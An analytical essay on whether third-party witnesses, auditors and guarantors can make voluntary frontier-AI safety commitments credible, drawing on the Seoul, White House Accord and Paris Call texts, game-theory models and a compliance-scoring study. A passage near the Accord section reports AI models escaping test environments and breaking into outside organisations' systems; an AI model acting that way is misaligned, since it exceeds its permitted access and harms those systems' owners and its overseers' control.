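# Can outside witnesses make voluntary safety commitments between AI developers credible?

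## What AI developers have promised one another, and who witnesses it

Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually called frontier developers, have signed a series of public safety promises. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The developers have promised to test models for dangerous abilities, to protect the model files from theft, to publish the conditions under which they would hold a model back and, in the latest round, to hire outside auditors. These promises are voluntary commitments, meaning that no law required them and none of the texts sets a legal penalty for breaking them.

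A voluntary safety commitment is credible if others have good reason to expect the company to keep it once keeping it becomes costly. The cost comes mostly from competition. Suppose developers A and B each promise not to release a new model until they have finished testing whether it can help with biological weapons. A spends six weeks on the tests, finds a problem and loses another month fixing it. B releases on schedule and announces that its tests went well. A cannot see B's test logs, so it cannot tell whether B tested quickly or skipped the work, and A has just given up ten weeks of sales. Next time, A will be tempted to test for a week and announce that all went well, even if B kept its promise.

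An outside witness is any third party that attests to a promise or to its performance, and the hope is that such a party could tell A some of what A cannot see. How much depends on the kind of witness. A countersigner signs or hosts the commitment, which fixes its wording and its date, so that B cannot later maintain that it promised something vaguer; a countersigner need not check anything afterwards. A tracker scores compliance from public information only. It can report that B published forty pages of test results with nothing in them about biology, but it cannot report whether B ran the tests it described. A verifier gets non-public access, to logs or unreleased models or staff, in order to test whether B is keeping its word. (The pledges of employee-like access for evaluators that some developers made in September 2026 would, if honoured, create verifiers.)

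A third party that undertakes to penalize whoever breaks the promise is a guarantor, whereas a witness, as such, imposes no penalty. The penalty might be a fine, a lost contract or a suspended licence. People confuse these roles partly because governments fill all of them. A president who hosts a signing ceremony is a countersigner, and becomes a guarantor only by undertaking to penalize a company that breaks its promise.

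### Washington 2023, Seoul 2024

The series began in July 2023, when the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September. The companies promised the administration and the public that they would, among other things, test the safety and security of their systems. The law firm Skadden's briefing *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) treats the commitments as a point of continuity between two administrations that otherwise emphasize their differences on AI. The White House acted as countersigner by hosting the event and publishing the text, but it appointed nobody to check whether the companies kept their promises and attached no consequence to breaking them. The officials who had collected the commitments left office in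 January 2025.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, are longer and much more specific. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, lists sixteen original signatories. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

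Each Seoul signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, explains how the developer chose them, and describes what the developer will do if a model reaches them. The strongest Seoul commitment is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

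Each company defines its own risk threshold, with "input from trusted actors", and assesses whether the remaining risk falls below it. Signatories also reserved the right to change their approach, provided they publish the change and their reasons. A developer could therefore loosen a threshold shortly before a release, explain why, and still have a fair claim to be in compliance.

The Seoul provisions on outsiders are looser still. Signatories are to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their adherence, so a company that answers "not at all" has kept its promise. Companies may leave commercially sensitive information out of their public reports, but should still share it with their home governments or an appointed body "as appropriate". A verifier could receive that information, but the text does not name one. The commitments did give trackers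 material to work with, because outsiders can read and grade a published framework. Researchers have since graded a number of them, though the text sets no penalty for a failing grade.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

The next American text followed a summer in which Anthropic reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents of their own. On 29 September 2026, President Trump met the industry's leaders at the White House, and they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026), the newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Duball uses the document's other name, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities,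 in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Six companies signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the people who did it: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Reports from December list SpaceX, another Musk company, where the September reports list xAI. The text is a single page plus a page of signatures, and under it each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four things:

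1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work as intended and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working.
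4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and sees to it that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and committed to them whether or not that happens. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirement, though Trump told reporters it was "morally binding".

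The four commitments had no dates in September. The dates came out of a meeting on 3 December between the six companies and the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them, drawing on the White House's statement. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The wording on board review is softer. By the same January date, the companies "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet and review compliance, according to the statement as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

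An outsider can check some of these deadlines on the day, such as whether a company has an auditor under contract on New Year's Eve. But nobody set a date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan points out, and nobody named a penalty for missing any of the deadlines. The order is also a little odd, because a company must have an auditor a month before it must have the minimum standards against which the auditor will presumably judge it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) carries a report from the news site Semafor that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement and that the agreement remains "nonbinding". Both descriptions seem right.

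The task force's leaders have sometimes talked as if it would guarantee the companies' commitments. In October they warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Trump's AI task force starts work*). Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system through which companies would give the government early warning of hacks and breaches. That system might in time give the government a limited role as a verifier. However, the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, and it has not said what consequences companies would face for failing to take responsibility. Until it does, the government is countersigning commitments and setting deadlines but not guaranteeing that companies will comply.

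### For and against self-policing

The administration chose this form on purpose. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump presented the Accord as proof that a divided industry can govern itself, and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, is a more detached endorsement. It calls the document in many ways a positive step toward a standard of self-regulation, but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

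Despite the ceremony, there is a decent argument for this arrangement. The four layers closely resemble the way large companies already check their accounts, with controls, internal audit, an outside auditor and a board committee that hears from all of them. Companies can adopt such a system in months, while a statute might take years, and legislators who later want a law will have a working model to copy. Six competitors have already signed the same page, and Congress has not reached a comparable agreement.

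Amodei, who signed the Accord, stressed to reporters that it was only "a start". Its audits lack the legal force of financial audits. The law compels a listed company to publish its auditor's opinion, and regulators can punish a company that falsifies its books. Under the Accord, as Mascellino describes its terms, the auditor reports to a committee of the audited company's own board. Two of the four layers consist of company staff watching other company staff, and the fourth is the company's own directors. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI already had people who noticed the danger, but no one with the power to make executives listen. A board committee might provide that power, though an internal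 team on its own would not.

Coverage is the other weak point. The Accord doesn't include Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed in Seoul, or any developer outside the United States. An Accord signatory that slows down to satisfy its auditor gets no assurance about those companies.

On balance, the defenders have a good case that the Accord took little time and few resources to set up and leaves room for something better. But its credibility depends on why a company would keep to it when doing so hurt the company, and they have said much less about that.

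### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's article that month was headlined *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Signatories promise outside testing of their models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

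The governments that countersigned the Call are also parties to it, since they signed the same text as the companies. The safety group seems right that the Call is weak, because it sets no deadlines or common risk limits that a signatory could break. The phrase "where appropriate" also leaves open who decides what is appropriate, and in practice that will usually be the developer.

### Promises side by side

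AI developers have mostly made parallel promises rather than promises to one another, although the name "Joint Commitment" suggests otherwise. They sign a shared text, but each company is responsible only for its own compliance. In Seoul, each company undertook to write its own framework with its own thresholds. If one signatory ignores its framework, the others have no grounds for complaint, and their own obligations don't change. Similarly, in the Accord, six companies each promised the government and the public that they would put four layers of control in place internally.

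A few clauses do run between companies. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet and work out common standards. Seoul's signatories agreed "to work toward information sharing", and the Paris Call's agreed to share alerts about incidents. These are duties to talk. None of them is the promise that would answer A's worry about B, which would have to be something like "we will hold this model back for as long as you hold back yours". (The cap on capabilities that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026 would be a promise of that sort.)

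One reason for the gap may be legal. An agreement between competitors to slow down their products sounds like what antitrust law exists to prevent. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of contributors whether an agreement among rival AI firms that safety requires slowing the rollout of new capabilities is ordinary safety cooperation, which existing law can already recognise, or needs special protection. Companies have asked for that protection. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that request more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree on limits to development. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that follows up the Accord. The antitrust risk gives a company some reason to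 hesitate before making its promise conditional on a rival's.

Parallel promises can still help A, but only if someone finds out whether B is keeping its promise and A learns the result. A report that goes only to B's board doesn't help A, however thorough the auditor was. Whether the promises help therefore depends largely on what the auditors see in 2027 and whom they may tell.

If all six auditors finished by the summer of 2027 and published full reports that the controls were in good order, everyone would know that the companies were complying, but not whether the audits had made them comply. The companies most willing to sign may be the ones that already had the controls. Crediting the audits with their conduct would then mistake a selection effect for an effect of monitoring, which is easy to do with any scheme that companies join by choice. Audits can also improve conduct without the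 auditor seeing any change, because engineers who expect an auditor in January may fix in December what they had ignored all year. Evidence that a witness can reveal whether a developer keeps its promise is therefore not evidence that having a witness makes the developer more likely to keep it, or vice versa.

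## When a third party makes a promise believable in theory

Developers A and B have each promised to finish testing before they release a new model. Each must decide whether to hold back as promised or breach. Suppose A's payoffs are as follows, and B's are the mirror image.

| | B holds back | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4 | 0 |
| A breaches | 3 | 2 |

The units are arbitrary. One could think of them as profit, minus whatever a developer loses when somebody's untested model causes a disaster.

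With these numbers, A does best when both hold back, so its only reason to breach is the fear that B will. If A thinks B will comply with probability *p*, A's average payoff is 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from breaching. A therefore does at least as well by holding back only if 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least 2/3.

Some developers say that they are in this position. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recall that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed. (It costs little to say this on a stage, of course.)

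### What a clean report is worth

Suppose A initially believes that B will keep its word with probability 0.6. A will breach anyway, because 0.6 is less than 2/3. If B reasons the same way about A, both end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

Now send in a verifier, who inspects B and reports to A. The verifier never raises a false alarm, and if B is in breach, finds it with probability *d*, the detection rate. A clean report is then certain if B complies and has probability 1 − *d* if B doesn't. By Bayes' rule, A's belief after a clean report is

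0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4(1 − *d*)).

A's choice changes at a detection rate of exactly 25%. A rate of 20% lifts A's belief to 65.2%, which isn't enough for A to hold back. At 30% it reaches 68.2% and A holds back, so an inspector who would miss seven breaches in ten can still change what A does. At 90% it reaches 93.8%.

A weak inspection is enough here only because A was nearly convinced beforehand. From a starting belief of 0.5, the verifier needs a detection rate of 50%. From 0.3 it needs about 79%, and from 0.1 about 94%. A also has to know roughly how good the verifier is. If A suspects that the inspectors saw only what B chose to show them, and so puts their detection rate at 10%, the same clean report raises A's belief only to 0.625.

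The calculation also assumes that the report arrives in time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, and each sees the other's progress only when a model is released, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races while its rival keeps to the pace of safety research gains a lead proportional to the lag, and keeps it even if the rival then starts racing too. When the danger of disaster is moderate, the firms can sustain restraint only if the lag is below a cutoff. When the danger is low enough, they race at any lag, and when it is high enough, they can sustain restraint at any lag. The paper names an embedded evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, as one way to shorten the lag. An embedded evaluator is a verifier whose staff work inside a developer and could therefore report on unreleased models.

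A report can reassure A even if it doesn't cover B's promise. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if reliable monitoring shows that a rival is far from a decisive system, the leader has time to stop and make its own system safe.

Better monitoring doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is irreversible, each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a delay, and each suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If it is high, two rational firms will very probably stop. In between, stopping at once and racing to the end are both equilibria, meaning that each firm does best by doing the same as the other. Fudenberg and Koh show that faster detection can then eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once, because a firm loses less by waiting. If A will learn within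 a week that B has stopped, A may as well continue until it hears, and B reasons the same way. The equilibrium returns only when detection becomes faster still. A countersigner can set a common date on which both must stop, which would presumably help.

### When breaching pays anyway

If the payoff for breaching alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company to release a new model now takes most of the market, A gets an average of 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, from breaching and 4*p* from holding back. A therefore gains 2 − *p* by breaching, which is 1 even if A is certain that B will comply. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, and no clean report, however accurate, will make A hold back, because A would only learn from it that it can breach alone.

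A will then comply only if a breach costs it something. Suppose the same verifier inspects A as well, and that a guarantor may punish any breach that comes to light. A complies if

detection rate × chance of a sanction × loss from the sanction > 2 − *p*.

A clean report on B produced a belief of 0.682, which makes A's gain from breaching about 1.32. Suppose punishment would cause A a loss of 10 and the detection rate is 30%. If the guarantor punishes half of the breaches it hears about, A expects to lose 1.5 by breaching, so it complies. If the guarantor punishes one in ten, A expects to lose 0.3, so it breaches.

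Better inspection doesn't make the promise credible if the guarantor is weak. With a 90% detection rate and a one-in-ten chance of a sanction, A expects to gain about 1.06 from a breach and lose 0.9. With perfect detection, it would just break even. The White House Accord has plans for auditors but no stated penalties, so it resembles this case, except to the extent that customers, employees or legislators would punish a breach themselves.

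In the example, B faces the same temptation as A, so A has no good reason to put the chance that B complies as high as 0.6 unless the sanction threatens B as well. If both face an expected penalty of 1.5, each will comply as long as it thinks the other will do so with probability at least one half. The penalty has turned the dilemma back into a problem of trust, in which clean reports are useful again. An expected penalty above 2 would make trust unnecessary.

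The rival can also punish a breach itself, so no guarantor is needed. Suppose B is complying and would resume development as soon as it learned of a breach by A, early enough to leave A with 2 instead of 5. A's average payoff from breaching is then 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, which falls below 4 once the detection rate *d* exceeds one third.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this idea for two countries that agree to pause frontier AI. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other finds out too late, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter a secret advance. The threat to race in response is credible, because a country that discovers the cheating prefers racing (1.0) to waiting (0.6). For both countries to be willing to pay for monitoring, it must also cost each of them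 less than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing.

The time inspectors have to detect cheating shrinks during the pause, and this is the clock in Gan's title. Computing power keeps growing, so a country that starts cheating later needs less time to catch up. In the example, the country that is behind needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it starts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 if it starts after two. Faster detection costs more, and after 18.9 months the countries would rather race than pay for it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it means that no agreement can start. Gan presents the figures as an illustration, and the direction of the effect matters more than the dates.

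I would not draw a strong conclusion from that 32% in either direction. At that rate, 68% of secret advances would still succeed. Deterrence works in the model because advancing in secret is, on average, no better than honest cooperation. A country that wanted to win more than the model assumes would try it and usually get away with it. Retaliation is also an unfortunate penalty, since it is the same race that the promise was meant to prevent. Under the parallel promises that AI companies have actually made, a developer that resumed in response to a rival's breach would be breaking its own promise to the government.

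### A signature with no inspection behind it

A countersigner who checks nothing has a detection rate of zero, so A learns nothing from the signature about what B is doing. The signature can still affect the other quantities in the example.

The third party first supplies a fixed text of the promise. Without one, B might excuse half of the breaches a witness found by claiming it never promised to avoid them. The expected penalty would then fall from 1.5 to 0.75, and B would again benefit from breaching.

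A public signing also creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows about the promise, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. This matters because A's belief about B depends on what A thinks B believes about A. If the two exchanged private assurances, each might wonder whether the other had taken its assurance seriously. Signing the same page in the same room reduces that doubt. In the original version of the game, where each developer wants to hold back if the other does, this might be enough to raise a belief of 0.6 above the threshold for holding back, but it has no effect when breaching alone yields 5.

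A third party can also widen the audience for a promise. Breaking a promise made beside a president embarrasses the president, and customers and employees will have heard about the promise too. Because more people can penalize the developer, a sanction is more likely, and the loss may also be larger. But the expected penalty is the product of these two factors and the chance of detection, so the size of the audience makes no difference if nobody ever finds the breach.

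Medieval notaries are a fair parallel. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, note that people in parts of medieval Europe widely used notaries to register apprenticeships, land sales and partnerships. They infer that a third party "without any binding authority" to enforce a contract was still valuable for honest dealing. The inference is reasonable, although a written record is also worth more where a court may later consult it.

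### Judges without a state

That paper is mainly about a witness with a more ambitious role, a private judge who keeps records. At the Champagne fairs of the 12th and 13th centuries, merchants from distant places promised each other to deliver goods or pay later. A merchant who cheated could go home, out of reach of any local court, so it isn't obvious why he would pay what a judge said he owed.

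In the model, an honest trade earns each merchant 1. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns more than that, and the partner takes a loss. No two merchants ever meet twice. If merchants knew how everyone had behaved, this wouldn't matter, because a cheat's next partner could punish him. If they know nothing about one another's past, Milgrom and colleagues prove that everybody cheats every time. The judge supplies just enough information to prevent this:

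1. Before trading, each merchant pays the judge a fee to learn whether his partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two merchants trade, honestly or otherwise.
3. A merchant whose partner cheated him can complain, at some cost, but only if he paid for the enquiry beforehand.
4. The judge, who in the basic model is always honest and always right, awards damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can force him, but a refusal goes on the record, and from then on nobody will trade honestly with him.

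The third step discourages merchants from skipping the fee and leaving others to keep track of cheats. A merchant who skips it loses his right to complain, and his partner, knowing this, will cheat him.

The system works if the damages fall within a certain range. They must cost the cheat at least what he gained by cheating and repay the victim for the trouble of complaining. They must also cost less than the cheat's future profits from honest trade, or he will refuse to pay and leave. If the enquiry fee is *Q* and a merchant values the next trade at a fraction *δ* of the present one, those future profits are worth (1 − *Q*)*δ*/(1 − *δ*). The range can be wide. In one of the paper's examples, cheating earns seven times as much as honesty, the fee takes a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any damages are lost in the transfer. Merchants still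 deal honestly if *δ* is at least 0.9.

In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, the historians Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) find that public institutions, rather than private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. This fits parts of the 1990 paper, which describes fairs that controlled who came in and locked up merchants caught cheating. The 1990 paper's theorems don't depend on what happened in Champagne, but the fairs can't be cited as proof that record-keeping has worked without a state.

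An AI counterpart would be a public register of unresolved audit findings that hospitals, banks and ministries consulted before buying an AI model. Three assumptions of the theoretical model fit this case badly. First, it assumes that a cheated merchant knows he has been cheated, so the judge only has to tell true complaints from false ones. When a developer skips a test for biological risks, its customers notice nothing, and someone has to discover the breach before anyone can complain. Second, merchants can easily refuse to deal with a cheat because another partner always comes along. A customer who boycotts one of the few frontier developers may have to accept a worse product. Third, the merchants expect to keep trading, but a developer that believes the next AI model will decide the race has a low *δ*. At *δ* = 0.5, all future honest trade is worth less than the profit on a single deal,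 so the record deters cheating only when the gain from it is small.

The judge may also be corrupt. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to damage an honest merchant's reputation unless he pays a bribe. If the merchant expects that paying once would lead to the same demand forever, he refuses, and the judge gains nothing by asking. This works only under a stricter condition than the one that keeps the merchants honest. With *δ* at 0.9, the stricter condition requires that cheating earn at most about 6.3 times the honest profit, but in the example above it earns seven times, so the condition fails. Milgrom and colleagues leave open the case that seems hardest to them, in which a guilty merchant pays the judge to hide his record.

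### What a certifier chooses to reveal

A profit-seeking certifier may reveal little even if it takes no bribes. Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) studies sellers who know the quality of their goods, buyers who don't, and a monopoly certifier that can test the goods and decide what to disclose. In a class of such markets, the certifier's best policy is to reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. The certifier then tells buyers very little but still captures a large share of the surplus.

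Suppose quality is worth anything from 0 to 10 to buyers, with every value equally likely, and the certifier passes every seller above zero. If buyers assume that uncertified goods are worthless, every seller needs a certificate. The certificate is worth the average quality, 5, and the certifier can charge every seller nearly that much. If it published exact scores instead, weak sellers would stay away, and it could earn at most 1.25 per seller. The certifier therefore earns more by passing everyone. In the game between A and B, such a certificate has a detection rate of roughly zero, so A's belief stays at 0.6.

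Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, and later work has qualified the result in other ways. His model takes quality as fixed, whereas a developer decides how carefully to test. *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets producers choose their quality and finds that what a monopoly certifier discloses strongly affects the quality they produce, though the certifier's signals are still noisy. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) argues that when certification is voluntary, the public can learn more from a pass mark than from an exact score, because a middling firm may submit to a test it can simply pass but avoid one that would publish its mediocre score.

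Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel (2026), in *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit*, get nearly the opposite of Lizzeri's result by letting the certifier sell its information in pieces. In their example, a landowner doesn't know whether a plot is stable enough to build on. An engineer could sell her a single report on stability, with a guaranteed sale at any price below 3/16 of the value of stable land. But suppose the land is unstable only if it has sinkholes and is also poorly compacted, with an even chance of each. The engineer can then sell a separate report on each for just under 1/8, with both sales guaranteed, and earn nearly 1/4 in total. Whatever reports land buyers expect the owner to have bought, she gains by quietly buying one more and showing it if it is favorable. As the engineer divides the information into more and more pieces in the most profitable way, land buyers end up learning everything.

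Which result applies to an AI developer depends on what is being certified. Before testing, a developer may not know whether its model is dangerous, which puts it in the landowner's position. But it knows whether it skipped the tests it promised to run, just as Lizzeri's sellers know the quality of their goods. Compliance certificates are therefore the ones a profit-seeking certifier has most reason to make uninformative.

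Who pays the certifier also matters. Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to leave some findings out. The detection rate that matters to A is therefore the chance that the auditor finds a breach multiplied by the chance that the auditor reports it. An auditor who finds 80% of breaches and reports 30% of those has a detection rate of 24%, just under the 25% that A needed. The usual answer is that a scandal would hurt an auditor far more than one unhappy client would. That deterrent requires somebody else to eventually discover what the auditor left out, and Barnett (2011), in *Intermediaries Revisited*, questions the general assumption that profit gives certifiers a reason to be accurate. Changing who pays is a more direct remedy, and economists have tested it in the field.

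### Whom A should believe

An unpaid witness can have the wrong motives too. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, models a mediator who tells one side of a dispute how willing the other side is to fight. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler that Britain would fight for the Falklands. The warning was true, but he didn't believe it. Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to send the same warning if it had been false. A neutral mediator has the same problem, because someone who only wants peace will tell each side that the other is ready to fight in order to win concessions. In this model, a party should believe such a warning only from a mediator who is partly on its own side.

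The 2003 model is about resolve, so it does not imply that A needs a friendly witness. A's problem is whether to trust B, which Kydd (2006) addresses in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*. In that model, a mediator biased toward one side is ineffective, and so is one who cares only about cooperation. In a single encounter, a mediator with no built-in commitment to honesty can build trust only if they care about the issue at stake, hold a moderate position on it, and are not too averse to conflict.

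A witness who wants as many companies as possible to hold back will tell developer A that developer B is complying, whatever B is doing, so A should ignore it. Suppose instead that the witness is an investor who owns equal shares in both companies and cares about their combined payoff. If B is complying, the investor wants A to hold back, because the total is then 8 instead of 3. If B is in breach, the investor wants A to breach as well, because the total is then 4 instead of 3. The investor therefore has no reason to lie to A in either case. This honesty depends on the payoffs, though. If breaching alone yields 5, a breach by B alone gives a total of 5, which is more than the 4 from both breaching, so the investor would rather A kept believing that B is complying.

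Safety organisations and governments that campaign for restraint have motives close to those of the witness whom A should ignore. But Kydd's 2006 conditions are for a single encounter. These organisations and governments will still be around next year, and a witness who wants A to listen again has a reason to be honest now. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues add, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, that deception is riskier for mediators from democracies because a free press is more likely to uncover it. Both arguments, like the earlier one about the auditor's reputation, depend on someone discovering the deception afterwards.

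Kydd's mediators also can offer only their word. A verifier who can show A the dated test logs needs less of A's trust, since A can judge the logs for itself. But B may well refuse to let a competitor see them, and arms-control inspectors have long faced the same conflict between transparency and security.

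## How published AI commitments were scored

Most of the public evidence on whether AI developers keep their promises comes from trackers, which grade developers against their published commitments. Tracking is inexpensive and needs nobody's permission, but trackers can assess only what developers choose to disclose. A developer that wants to use a grade to judge whether another developer has kept its word needs to know how the tracker arrived at that grade.

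In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the first comprehensive attempt to score published AI commitments. They scored all sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments, fifteen in 2023 and Apple in July 2024.

### From eight promises to thirty questions

The White House text contains eight commitments, most of them too broad to mark as simply kept or broken. Wang and colleagues split each one into two to seven indicators, using the text's own words, for thirty in total. The commitment on societal risks, for instance, became four indicators, covering whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. A company gets one point for an indicator if its own public documents show that it did what the text describes, and zero otherwise.

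Sixteen companies and thirty indicators make 480 scores. The researchers reached them in four steps:

1. They collected each company's main documents about its AI products, such as blog posts, technical reports and safety frameworks.
2. For every score, they asked the AI search service Perplexity what the company had done on that point since the beginning of 2023, and checked the pages it returned.
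3. Two of them scored everything independently, with a source and a quotation to justify each score.
4. Where the two disagreed, all four researchers discussed the case and settled on a score.

The scorers ignored anything that appeared after 31 December 2024. They also ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, because they thought it fairer to let companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish.

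The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 cases (75.6%). Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which seems a little generous. Two people who each awarded points at random in 53% of cases would agree about half the time, so the scorers' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to the commitments' vague wording, and they wrote more specific criteria as they went along.

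The researchers don't describe giving companies a chance to see their draft scores and point out missed documents. Some companies could have lost points as a result because, as the researchers note, companies often take old documents down or bury them several layers deep on their websites.

### The scores

On average, the companies earned 53.3% of the points, or 256 out of 480 in total. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, or four points.

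The 53.3% comes from the results section of the version published at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics. That version's abstract has 54%, the abstract that Wang and colleagues posted on the conference's website has 52%, and the longer version with appendices has 53%. People quote all three, but the differences don't affect any important conclusion.

The longer version breaks the scores down by commitment:

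| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find flaws) | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

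Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The headline average score for protecting them is 17%, with eleven companies at zero. The results section gives 22.9% only because it includes full marks for Palantir, which the headline figure counts as a zero. The researchers gave Palantir full marks by default because, to their knowledge, it doesn't develop frontier models.

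Even 17% is hard to interpret as a measure of carelessness, because the White House text asks companies to protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights. Meta and Stability AI, which both scored zero, let anyone download the weights of the models used to score them. Both still had something to protect before release, but much less than OpenAI did.

The same kind of default raised the watermarking score to 92%. Half of the companies got full marks because they had no flagship model that generates sound or images. The other eight averaged about 84%, which is still the best result in the table. Across the whole study, 36 of the 256 points awarded were for promises that didn't apply to the companies receiving them. Without those cases, the companies earned 220 of the remaining 444 possible points, or 49.5%, and Palantir would lose half of its fourteen points.

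Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while those that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because the researchers accepted Forum membership as proof of two of the information-sharing indicators. Those indicators account for only two of the thirty points, or 6.7 percentage points, so most of the gap must have another cause. The July signatories and the Forum members are also nearly the same companies, since Inflection, which scored 36.7%, is the only July signatory outside the Forum.

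### How Google lost a point

Google's score for third-party reporting depended heavily on a single word. The commitment concerns bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find and report flaws. Signatories promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for their most powerful models, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs".

Wang and colleagues split the sentence stating this commitment into two indicators, one for establishing a bounty and one for including AI systems in an existing programme. Google extended its existing bounty programme to attacks specific to generative AI, so it got the second point. It didn't get the first because it hadn't set up a new bounty. It therefore scored one out of two, or 50%, for the commitment.

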